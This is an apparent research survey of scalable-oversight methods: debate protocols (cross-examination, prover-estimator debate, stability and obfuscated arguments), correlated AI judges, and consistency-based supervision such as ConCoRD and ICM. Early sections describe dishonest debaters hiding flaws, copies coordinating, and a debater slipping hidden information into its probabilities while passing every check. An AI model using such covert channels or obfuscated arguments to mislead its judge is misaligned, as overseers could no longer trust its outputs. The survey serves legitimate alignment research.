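Copies with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) might also coordinate without communicating. This doesn't improve their odds in the ring example, because the calculation already allows for any plan the players agree on in advance. They could do better only if they knew what the referee had asked the other copy. In a debate in ordinary language, the wording of a question might reveal this. A copy asked whether "the iceberg" includes the air can probably guess that somebody is attacking the step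 about displacement. That guess is less useful to the dishonest debater if Bob asks before he chooses which step to dispute.

Barnes and colleagues were more concerned that training might never stabilize. A dishonest debater does best when its own copies agree with each other but its opponent, which is also a copy, can't predict what they will say. The researchers compared this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. All four players are copies, teammates lose if they choose different moves, and they have no secret way to coordinate. If a team always plays rock, the other team learns to play paper, but if teammates choose at random, they fail to match two times in three. The researchers thought the game had no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that both teams would stick to, and that this could make training unstable.

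A debater can also tell a single, accurate story and still use it for another purpose. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied a version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice gives a probability at each step and Bob can stop the debate to have one of them checked. This version also uses cross-examination to settle chance events. Each debater asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number, and the sum of the two decides the outcome, so neither side can steer it. The judge has to tolerate small errors in Alice's probabilities. If an error in a single answer shifts the conclusion by no more than the size of that error, the rules allow an error of up to one part in 600.

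Holland and colleagues showed mathematically that Alice can bias her probabilities slightly in one direction at every step to pass on information unrelated to the question, and still win. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Each probability passes its own check, and the bias becomes visible only when someone compares many of them. To counter this, the researchers have the cross-examiner look for persistent errors across a window of several rounds. This limits the particular strategy they studied but gives the judge more work, and it doesn't guarantee that a debate carries no hidden information.

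### Trials with language models

In the best-known experiment on cross-examining language models, *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one model made a factual claim and another questioned it. The examiner asked some opening questions, followed up for at most five turns, and then judged whether the claim was correct. In one case, a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera, but answered Hymenaeus when the examiner asked who the god of marriage was.

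The researchers tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and LLaMA, all now very old models, on four collections of factual questions. Cross-examination caught more than 70 percent of the false claims, and more than 80 percent of the claims it rejected were false. When ChatGPT played both roles, one version of the method caught 76 to 84 percent of false claims, depending on the collection, but 13 to 18 percent of the claims it rejected were correct. Simply asking the model whether it was sure caught 18 to 36 percent of the false claims.

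These models were making mistakes, not trying to win a debate. The model under examination could also see its earlier answers, which would have helped it stay consistent. Questioning separate copies might expose more errors, but might also produce more accidental contradictions. The experiment shows that follow-up questions can reveal false claims about simple facts, but it is much weaker evidence that they would work against a debater trained to hide a flaw in a program.

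More recent work often compares different models instead of copies of the same one. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) has a model look for recurring differences between one response and several others, then write a corrected version. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure the probability that a second model assigns to the words of the first model's answer. They argue that a model's own uncertainty is a poor guide when the model is confident and wrong. Cross-examination has the same weakness, since every copy of such a model will probably repeat the mistake. A different model may not make that mistake, but disagreement between two models doesn't show that either has contradicted itself.

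As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a trial of the full procedure, with saved copies that can't see the later debate and debaters trained to win. No one seems to have combined it with the newest debate designs either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this as an open problem in its Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that prover-estimator debate, in which one AI makes claims and another estimates how likely they are, drops the counterarguments of the original debate game. AISI asks whether researchers can restore them, and then add cross-examination, without letting obfuscated arguments back in. It also suggests trying techniques from multi-prover proofs.

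The combination could be useful because an estimator may have to give a probability for an ambiguous sentence before it knows which meaning the other AI will defend. But theorists have recently worked on other problems. Holland and colleagues started from the older doubly-efficient design. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) does without the second debater, partly because two AI systems may differ in ability and both may be untruthful. One of its methods applies to computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements they rely on are wrong.

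## Can a debate use probabilities when nobody can locate the flaw?

Bob can often tell that an argument is wrong without knowing where. When Alice hid coins under cups, he knew one of her four claims was false, but the rules made him choose one to dispute, and he would usually pick a true one and lose.

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 and revised in July 2026, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice, instead of Bob, then chooses which subclaim to examine next, and she scores by showing that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. Someone still has to find a mistake, but now Alice has to find it in Bob's probabilities.

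### How the scoring works

Alice starts by saying whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. The system uses that probability to draw a random yes or no, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.

In each round, Alice says whether Bob's latest probability for a claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims. Bob then gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and together these imply a new probability for the claim. If it differs from his old one in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference from Bob on average, and if it differs in the other direction, she loses it to him. She then picks a subclaim, and the next round is about Bob's probability for that subclaim. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice either gains the gap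 between Bob's probability and the judge's answer from Bob or loses it to him.

The stakes rise each round by a fixed factor, ρ (rho). If ρ is 3 and the last round is worth up to 1 point, the round before it is worth up to a third of a point, and the one before that up to a ninth. The opening reward is the smallest.

In the coin example, Bob gives the statement that 9 is prime a probability of zero. He then says that one of the four claims is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This is consistent with the zero he gave, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She has to pick a claim, and Bob's probability for it is 75 percent. If she says this is too low, the judge will find the claim true three times out of four, and she gains 0.25 each time. The other time she loses 0.75, so her average is zero. Saying 75 percent is too high doesn't help her either.

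### One giant Python function

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives a more realistic example. A programmer submits a change that puts all of a task's logic into one giant Python function. The function probably has many bugs, but a reviewer can't be sure where they are, and the programmer probably doesn't know either. Under the older rules, the reviewer has to find one. Under the new rules, a reviewer who suspects two bugs in ten blocks of code can give each block an 80 percent chance of being correct and the whole function almost no chance. Alice gains only if she can tell which blocks deserve more or less than 80 percent.

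Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works in general. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. Nearly all her score then comes from the opening reward, which is proportional to how often her answers are right. The guarantee covers her average over many questions, so she may still give a false answer to a particular question without being caught.

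A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the design assumes Alice and Bob have the same knowledge, as two copies of one model might if Bob could also see Alice's reasoning. If Alice is a stronger model, he said, we should expect arguments she can navigate but Bob can't defend against. In the giant function example, if Alice knows that the seventh block is fine, she can pick it, say that 80 percent is too low, and collect 0.2 points while defending a broken program.

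### When a true claim wins

The rules also have to protect an honest Alice from a Bob who doubts everything. Suppose her claim is true because six of nine studies support it, and the judge can check any one study. With ρ at 3, the opening reward is 1/9 of a point, the round where she lists the studies is worth up to 1/3, and the judge's round is worth up to 1. If Bob is also honest, Alice scores 0.11.

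Now suppose Bob gives Alice's claim only a 40 percent chance. This reduces her average opening reward to 0.04. She says that his figure is too low and lists the studies. If Bob admits that they are sound, his probability for the claim rises to 100 percent, and Alice scores a third of the 60-point difference, which is 0.2. If he sticks to 40 percent, he has to give at least one of the six studies a probability of 80 percent or less. Alice picks that study, the judge confirms it, and she again scores 0.2. Either way, Bob loses 0.24 points in total, more than twice what he would have lost by answering honestly.

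The result is different if the claim rests on twenty steps that must all hold. Bob can defend his 40 percent by giving each step a 97 percent chance and saying that no two would fail together. Whichever step Alice picks, she gains only 0.03. She finishes with 0.07 points instead of 0.11, so Bob gains by doubting a true claim. The designers could fix this by making the stakes rise twentyfold, but the opening reward would then shrink to 1/400 of a point.

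### Calculating stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step of an argument ρ-stable if errors in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims shift his probability for the conclusion by at most ρ times the largest error. This bound must hold however he lets the errors coincide.

In the example of the nine studies, suppose Bob may doubt each of the six favourable ones by up to 10 percentage points, or 60 points in total. The conclusion fails only if at least two of the six fail together, so he can doubt it by at most 30 points. He reaches this limit by giving each of the 15 possible pairs a 2 percent chance of failing together. Each study belongs to five pairs, so its chance of failing is 10 percent. Since 10 points of doubt about each study become 30 about the conclusion, ρ is 3.

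When a conclusion needs all nine steps to hold, a single failure overturns it. Bob can give each step a 10 percent chance of being the only one that fails, which adds up to 90 percent doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is 9. In simple cases like these, ρ is the number of claims the conclusion relies on divided by the number that must fail to overturn it.

| Argument | Claims it relies on | Failures that overturn it | ρ |
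|---|---|---|---|
| All nine studies support the conclusion | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Six of nine support it | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Five of nine support it | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Nine steps must all hold | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| A program is broken because of one known bug | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows that a claim and its denial can differ greatly in stability. Alice needs to point to only one bug to show that a program is broken, but to show that it works, she needs every part to be right.

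### Ten splits of a program

The factor ρ applies every time Alice splits a claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the strength of the debate's training signal, roughly how much better an honest Alice scores than a dishonest one. This signal shrinks as 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>, where d is the number of successive splits. (The reward in their theorem has one more factor of ρ, for the opening estimate.) If Bob instead picked branches at random, as in the older kind of debate, the signal would shrink as 1/q<sup>d</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims in each split.

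Suppose a program has 1,024 parts that must all be right. Alice splits the claim that it works into two halves, then keeps splitting one of the resulting halves until she reaches a single part after ten splits. Both halves have to be right each time, so ρ is 2 and the signal is 1/2<sup>10</sup>, or 1/1,024. But q is also 2, so a reviewer who picks branches at random has the same 1/1,024 chance of reaching a single faulty part. Using probabilities therefore gains nothing over exploring the full tree. Wider splits don't help, because two splits into 32 parts give 1/32², which is again 1/1,024.

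Overlapping evidence works much better. If every claim rests on nine others, six of which support it, five splits produce 9<sup>5</sup>, or 59,049, claims at the bottom. The signal is 1/3<sup>5</sup>, or 1/243.

Most strongly constrained problems are like the program. A timetable with 300 entries works only if none of its 44,850 pairs clash, so an argument that checks them pair by pair has a ρ of 44,850, however Alice groups them. The protocol remains sound, since a dishonest Alice still can't expect to gain by lying. But it rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments, unless the designers set ρ so high that debate loses its advantage over a full search. At a lower ρ, a giant Python function that happens to be correct does as badly as one full of bugs if neither debater can tell them apart.

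Some researchers think it is reasonable to reject unstable arguments. Li and colleagues say that we should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgement at every step and collapses if one judgement changes. *How to Avoid Debate* similarly restricts one of its methods to computations that survive a few wrong answers, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could reverse doesn't mean much.

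This is less persuasive for code, where many steps have definite answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formal proof, for subclaims that are precise enough. Hundreds of fragile steps could then become one claim that the judge has no reason to doubt, and the debaters could concentrate on questions such as whether the program does what its users wanted.

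### The theorem that failed

The first preprint defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. In that version, Bob gave his probabilities one at a time, each conditional on the answers to the earlier subclaims, and the definition covered only cases where all these conditional probabilities were nearly right. The 2026 definition instead limits the errors in the marginal probabilities, which describe each subclaim taken alone.

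Suppose all nine studies are sound, but Bob says there is a 10 percent chance that all of them are worthless and a 90 percent chance that none is. His marginal probability for each study is wrong by only 10 points. But he is certain that if the first study is worthless, the second is too, and that conditional probability is wrong by 100 points. The old definition therefore placed no limit on the damage Bob could do. It also required errors to shrink between the subclaims and the conclusion, but Bob doubts the conclusion by the same 10 points as each study. Under the new definition, ρ can't be less than 1 for any conclusion that the subclaims could overturn, and the rising stakes make up for errors that grow.

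### What the estimator has to pay

Bob's probabilities may be expensive to produce. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that he needs a circuit whose size grows at most in proportion to

q · 2<sup>3q</sup> · n · d² / η².

Here n is the length of the question and η is the extra score Alice might still gain by exploiting Bob's errors. The exponential part arises because Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and q subclaims have 2<sup>q</sup> combinations. The value of 2<sup>3q</sup> is 64 for two subclaims, about 134 million for nine, and about 10<sup>18</sup> for twenty.

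Each extra subclaim therefore multiplies the bound by more than eight, so Alice can add only limited redundancy. If she adds two favourable studies to her nine, eight of eleven now support the conclusion. Overturning it takes three failures instead of two, so ρ falls from 3 to 2.67, but Bob's bound grows more than 64-fold. Alice could keep each split small by arranging her evidence in layers, but this makes the argument somewhat less stable. Nine studies that all support the conclusion have a ρ of 1.8 in a single vote and 2.25 if she divides them into three groups of three and takes a majority of the groups.

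The allowance η must also be smaller than the reward for honesty, or Alice could gain enough by exploiting Bob to offset what she loses by lying. In the example with 1,024 parts, this makes 1/η² more than four million. The formula is an upper bound and counts computer operations, which take much less effort than human judgements, but it gives little reason to expect the debate to save work on arguments like that one.

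The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find this Bob. It uses a procedure that starts with arbitrary probabilities and corrects them repeatedly until Alice can't distinguish them from the truth. A limited number of corrections is enough, so a Bob of limited size exists. But making the corrections requires knowing the true answers, which would take exponential computing power. UK AISI thinks this much computation is probably necessary in general and invites researchers to look for assumptions that would avoid it. In practice, developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a good enough estimator.

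Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to try this, using reading-comprehension questions about long passages. They trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, updating the estimator five times for every update to the prover. The estimator's probabilities didn't improve reliably, and its accuracy in the run with the smallest model stayed around 60 percent. The prover hardly changed. In a sample debate after training, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50 percent.

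Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way language models learn. Their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the weakness of the models, which were tiny by 2026 standards and struggled to split a claim sensibly. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow and included no test with hidden flaws, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a capable estimator could defeat an obfuscated argument.

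### A simpler game, and a limit

The researchers who corrected the theorem later designed a simpler game with Brown-Cohen, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob wins at once if he can show that ρ for this split exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with a higher chance of picking those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

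Bob only has to judge how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not whether any of them is true. If Alice says that six of nine studies support a false conclusion, at least two of the six must be bad, so Bob will pick a bad one at least a third of the time if he chooses among the six at random. After five such splits, he catches her with a probability of at least 1/243. About 727 debates give him a 95 percent chance of catching her at least once, and that is far fewer than the 59,049 claims at the bottom of the tree.

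This game works for the same arguments as prover-estimator debate, but it has a stronger guarantee, which holds for each question. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so he has to keep adapting to her during training.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which can be queried but not inspected. If each part of the program with 1,024 parts raises a different question for the judge, a checker must ask at least 820 of these questions to be right nine times out of ten, even if the checker can see the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help.

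Some protocols in complexity theory avoid such limits by using the internal workings of the computation they check. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, since someone would have to read the code that implements that judgement. But their bound assumes that Bob learns about the parts only by asking, so a Bob who already knows which part is faulty can still go straight to it.

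### Do nine witnesses count as nine?

The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate offered a way to turn fragile arguments into stable ones. Alice supports each human judgement in her argument with several independent pieces of evidence and accepts what the majority of them support. John von Neumann used the same idea in the 1950s to design reliable machines from unreliable parts.

Suppose an argument has nine steps that must all hold, and one witness vouches for each. If each witness is wrong 5 percent of the time, at least one step fails 37 percent of the time. With five independent witnesses per step and a majority vote, that figure falls to about 1 percent, but only because the witnesses err independently. The 2026 definition of stability lets Bob assume that witnesses fail together, and by that measure the extra witnesses make matters worse, raising ρ from 9 to 15.

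Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that asking the judge about individual pieces of evidence cannot establish that the pieces are independent. If Alice uses majority votes to make her argument stable, the safety of the debate therefore depends on knowing in some other way that the evidence is independent.

Even a little correlation puts a limit on what more evidence can achieve. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

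k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Here φ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ. With a correlation of 0.01, a hundred votes are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, a thousand to about 91, and no number of votes to more than 100.

Kohli measured much higher correlations among AI judges. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the logical relationship between the sentences in 1,000 pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding similar models could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right 91 percent of the time, though nine independent judges of this quality would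 almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

These models are now old, and people often disagree about such sentences. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

A majority can be even less reliable than these figures suggest, because the formula measures how precisely the votes determine an average and is a poor guide to rare disasters. An independent student's note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, considers a blind spot that occasionally makes every piece of evidence wrong, like the faulty laboratory test in the drug example. If each piece is wrong 5 percent of the time and the correlation is 0.01, such a blind spot could occur in about one in 1,900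 cases. When it does, the majority is wrong however many votes there are. Checking pieces one at a time can't reveal the blind spot, since each has the expected error rate. The student suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates, but acknowledges that a patient adversary could build up a clean record first.

Tests are the obvious source of redundant evidence in software. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that Alice would have to provide enough reliable tests to make her program convincing even if Bob doubts each one. But the 27 one-line tests used by the team rebuilding a compiler gave no more evidence about the fault it missed than a single test would have. Human judges have the same problem. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests making computations more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people, but UK AISI points out that people's biases are highly correlated across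 judges and over time.

Extra evidence also can't repair a mistake about what the question means. UK AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable point, for example where Alice spells out the problem before presenting her evidence. If she misreads the end date of a hotel booking, tests based on her reading will support the wrong program, however many she runs. The theorems assume that such steps are known to everyone, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It hopes that avoiding deliberate mistakes at these points will require less stability than avoiding accidental ones, but nobody has yet made this precise.

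### Barnes's objections

Beth Barnes, whose experiments uncovered obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for methods that split claims. She also found the paper's title, with its claim of avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading.

Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case for debate, asked why. He thought that most people who worried about obfuscated arguments should revise their views significantly, unless they already knew that these arguments threaten only completeness, the ability of true claims to win. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. Anyone can stop dishonest arguments from winning by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Her team had wanted to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest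 ones that look the same, and she didn't think the new protocol solved their original examples. The calculations above support her, because the protocol still doesn't help a long honest argument in which every step must hold.

Another reader asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that the 2025 definition ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Since the correction, designers can allow such arguments by choosing a large enough ρ, but they lose the advantage over a full search.

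Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment. He added that a stable argument is useful only if it is also compact and Alice can answer the claims in it. Without the last condition, she could rewrite a problem using polynomials, much as the table of 10,007 numbers encoded the colours of 101 people. There would then always be lots of independent evidence, but perhaps nobody could work out what it was.

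Barnes saw reasons for hope. The problem may be rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because most things that debaters know have a compact and stable argument. She thought exceptions were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. But she also said that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

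Pfau considered it a priority to find out how often stable arguments exist. He proposed a test in which two debaters argue about whether a textbook proof uses a particular theorem. The debaters can see the proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence that a proof is natural would look like.

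Barnes also hoped for a protocol that could show whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there was one. The proof behind a primality test and the list of ranges for RSA-2048 both fail if a single step is wrong, but mathematicians can quickly see whether a step in the proof is correct. A judge who could recognize this difference could trust the proof and reject the list.

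## Does forcing a model's answers to agree with one another find the error?

A contradiction shows that a model has made a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40 percent chance of getting through the group stage. Argentina can't win without getting through, so at least one of the figures is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed testing AI systems this way on tasks where people can't judge the answers themselves. But the contradiction doesn't show which figure is wrong, so a supervisor is like a debater who knows that an argument has a flaw but can't find it.

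Other researchers have tried to use the contradiction to find the right answer, either by changing a model's answers until they agree or by training the model on answers that agree. These methods mostly compare answers to different but logically related questions, whereas cross-examination involves asking copies of a model about the same statement.

### Chess positions and election odds

Each test by Fluri and colleagues starts from a rule that people can verify: if questions are related in a certain way, their correct answers must be related too. The tester collects questions that fit the rule, gets the model's answers, and checks whether they break it.

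The researchers tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent, or about 180 positions. Playing the program's recommended move should also barely change its rating. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68 percent, but this fell to zero after the recommended move, which allowed White to force checkmate.

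Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before giving a rating cut the failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. An algorithm that searched for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A model that does well on random tests can therefore still fail often elsewhere, and Fluri and colleagues note that proving a model consistent is intractable for most rules.

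*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) automates consistency checking for predictions about world events. A language model takes a question, such as whether a party will win an election, and writes related ones, such as whether the party will lose. Another query checks that the questions are related as intended. The forecaster then answers each question separately, and the system scores the answers against one of ten consistency rules.

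The score is based on how much money a bettor could make from the contradiction. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60 percent chance of winning, a bettor can sell the forecaster a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays one dollar if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most one dollar. Paleka and colleagues counted a failure when the contradiction was at least as bad as giving an event a 50 percent chance of happening and a 60 percent chance of not happening. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58 percent of tests of this kind on questions from prediction markets.

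Forecasters that contradicted themselves less also tended to be more accurate. On the market questions, the correlation between a forecaster's errors and its violations of a rule about conditional probabilities was 0.92. The correlation was much weaker for some other rules, and on questions from news articles it was slightly negative for the rule about opposites. The sample of forecasters was small, and better models may simply be better at both consistency and accuracy.

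Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and replaces its forecasts with the consistent forecasts a bettor would use to exploit their contradictions. The new forecasts broke the targeted rule less often, but they didn't reliably follow other rules better or predict events more accurately. A forecaster that answers 50 percent to every question would perfectly satisfy the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent. Corrections can also leave a contradiction in place. If a model answers three wordings of one question with 50, 60 and 70 percent, averaging each of the first two answers with the next gives 55 and 65, which still disagree.

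### Repairing three claims about a program

A more ambitious approach is to use a constraint solver to find the most plausible set of answers that fit together. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called ConCoRD that does this. One model proposes answers and estimates how likely each one is. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, compares the answers in pairs. A solver then chooses the set of answers with the best overall score. In the paper's example, the first model ranks Tbilisi first as the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia. The second model detects a contradiction, so the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to the runner-up, Kabul.

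The same scoring works less well on the earlier program with a list of numbers. Suppose a model has examined the code and makes three claims:

- A. *add* always puts a new number at the end of the list (90 percent).
- B. *find* uses binary search, which needs the list to be in order (80 percent).
- C. A user can always find a number after adding it (70 percent).

If nothing else in the program sorts the list, these claims can't all be true. The penalty for dropping a claim with probability p is its log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Claim A has odds of 9 to 1, so the penalty for dropping it is ln 9, or 2.20. If the solver drops more than one claim, it adds their penalties.

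| Claim dropped | Cost | Chance that only this claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | 11% |
| B | 1.39 | 25% |
| C | 0.85 | 44% |

The solver drops C, because that carries the smallest penalty, and concludes that the program is broken. But perhaps A is the false claim, and *add* puts each number in its proper place. The program then works, and the solver has thrown out a true claim and kept a false one. The remaining claims agree with each other, so another consistency test won't reveal the mistake.

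The last column assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate and that the claims are independent apart from the contradiction. There is also a 20 percent chance that more than one claim is false. So even under these favourable assumptions, the best repair is wrong more than half the time.

ConCoRD would not even find this contradiction, because any two of the claims can be true together. A solver can catch some contradictions that involve many claims, such as the one in the ring of 101 people, because each rule there concerns only two neighbours and the solver checks all the rules at once. The program needs a rule about three claims, which comparing pairs cannot supply. Paleka and colleagues' tests include rules about as many as four forecasts, but they check each group separately, so they could miss a contradiction that runs through a hundred forecasts.

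Somebody also has to know that the rule applies. If another function sorts the list before every search, A, B and C are all true and nothing needs repair. Mitchell and colleagues allow for this doubt by letting the solver break a rule for a penalty that depends on the second model's confidence in it. With their scoring and equal weight for both models, the solver would keep all three claims unless the second model's confidence that they conflict was above 57 percent.

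ConCoRD improved the accuracy of real models. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on 12,636 simple facts about 85 things, such as whether a lion can drink liquids. For the smaller of two question-answering models, the F1 score, which balances false positives against misses, rose from 0.831 to 0.914. ConCoRD normally relies on another model's guesses about which answers are compatible. When the researchers replaced those guesses with rules that people had collected, the answers became slightly more consistent but less accurate. They obeyed 93.4 percent of the rules instead of 92.0, but the F1 score was only 0.862.

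In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) applied a solver to a model's explanations. They asked GPT-3 to explain why a statement was true and why it was false. They then did the same for each explanation, unless GPT-3 gave opposite verdicts on the explanation and its negation, which they counted as confidence. The solver looked for the truth values that best fitted the whole tree of explanations. On a set of factual claims called CREAK, accuracy rose from 60 percent with ordinary prompting to 85 percent. This is impressive for such a weak model and shows that a solver can get a right answer out of partly wrong explanations.

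These trees had at most 18 explanations. Three claims have only eight combinations of true and false, but 300 have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard in general. Solvers handle many large problems well in practice, but they can't be relied on to find the smallest repair for a big program, and even that repair may drop the wrong claim.

### Training on the labels that fit together

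Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) goes a step further by using consistent answers as training data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, designed it for tasks where people can't provide reliable labels. The task might be to label proposed solutions to maths problems as right or wrong. ICM looks for labels with a high value of

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

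Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others, and α sets its weight. A contradiction is a pair of labels that breaks a simple rule, such as that two different answers to the same problem can't both be right. Without these rules, the search can sometimes score well by giving every example the same label.

The search starts by randomly labelling about eight examples. It then picks another example, has the model label it given the existing labels, and resolves any contradiction by trying the consistent options for the two examples involved. It keeps the new label if the score goes up. It also occasionally keeps one that lowers the score, but less often as the search continues. Finding the best labels exactly is infeasible for more than about a thousand examples. After the search, the developers train the model on the labels it produced.

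On school maths, a Llama model trained this way judged solutions correctly 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent for one trained on the true labels. When judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, it scored 68.0 percent, compared with 65.5 percent for a model trained on people's labels. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It matched an assistant trained with human labels on average, but did worse at maths and coding, where they suspected the human labels were better.

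*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also tests ICM on a task it was expected to fail. The right answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the labels that fitted together best had nothing to do with the sun. A reader of the forum post of the same name, which announced the method, tried it on everyday moral dilemmas without specifying what to look for. The model described the resulting labels as separating restraint and self-care from assertiveness and duty. This distinction is coherent, but not necessarily the one a supervisor wants. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei have since applied ICM to moral benchmarks, where people find it hard to agree on true labels.

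Later work casts doubt on how much of the improvement comes from ICM's search. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with simpler ones. Showing a model a few examples with random labels closed between 53 and 93 percent of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples, while enforcing the rules about contradictions, closed 83 to 100 percent. When the researchers trained on about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, the true labels gave much better results than these methods.

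They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On the task about helpful replies, its labels reached about 75 percent accuracy and then fell to 46 percent, and a developer without true labels would not have known when to stop. On a benchmark about common misconceptions, they found that the consistency rules revealed information about the answers. The rules specified which replies to a question had the same true label, so recognizing one obvious falsehood could settle several others. The method's results therefore depend heavily on the constraints people supply.

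In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on harder data, including one similar to ICM that needs less compute. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Most also did poorly at detecting malicious computer commands when 99 percent of the training examples were safe, a realistic proportion when looking for rare faults. The researchers warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no true labels to compare with.

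*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why this kind of training works. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the original model gives to a whole set of answers, and proves an accuracy guarantee that is stronger the closer the original model is to the truth. Coherence therefore depends on what the model has already learned, including its mistakes.

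In their example, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. 35 percent choose mustard for burgers and 35 percent choose ketchup for fries, but only 17.5 percent choose that combination. The most coherent guess about a stranger is mayonnaise on both, which is entirely right 30 percent of the time. But guessing mustard and ketchup gets more individual answers right, 35 percent instead of 30. Maximizing the joint probability is usually better for a program, where one wrong part can spoil the whole, but it may not be for a survey.

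Pushing coherence too far can also make answers worse. Qiu and colleagues repeatedly had a small Llama model revise its answers to 100 maths problems in light of its other answers. Over 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 25 to 36 percent, but the best round of each run averaged 46 percent and typically came about halfway through. Some of that difference is luck, since picking the best of 40 noisy scores overstates accuracy. But in early trials the model sometimes got stuck, which the researchers attribute to its settling on answers that were coherent but poor. They reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original behaviour.

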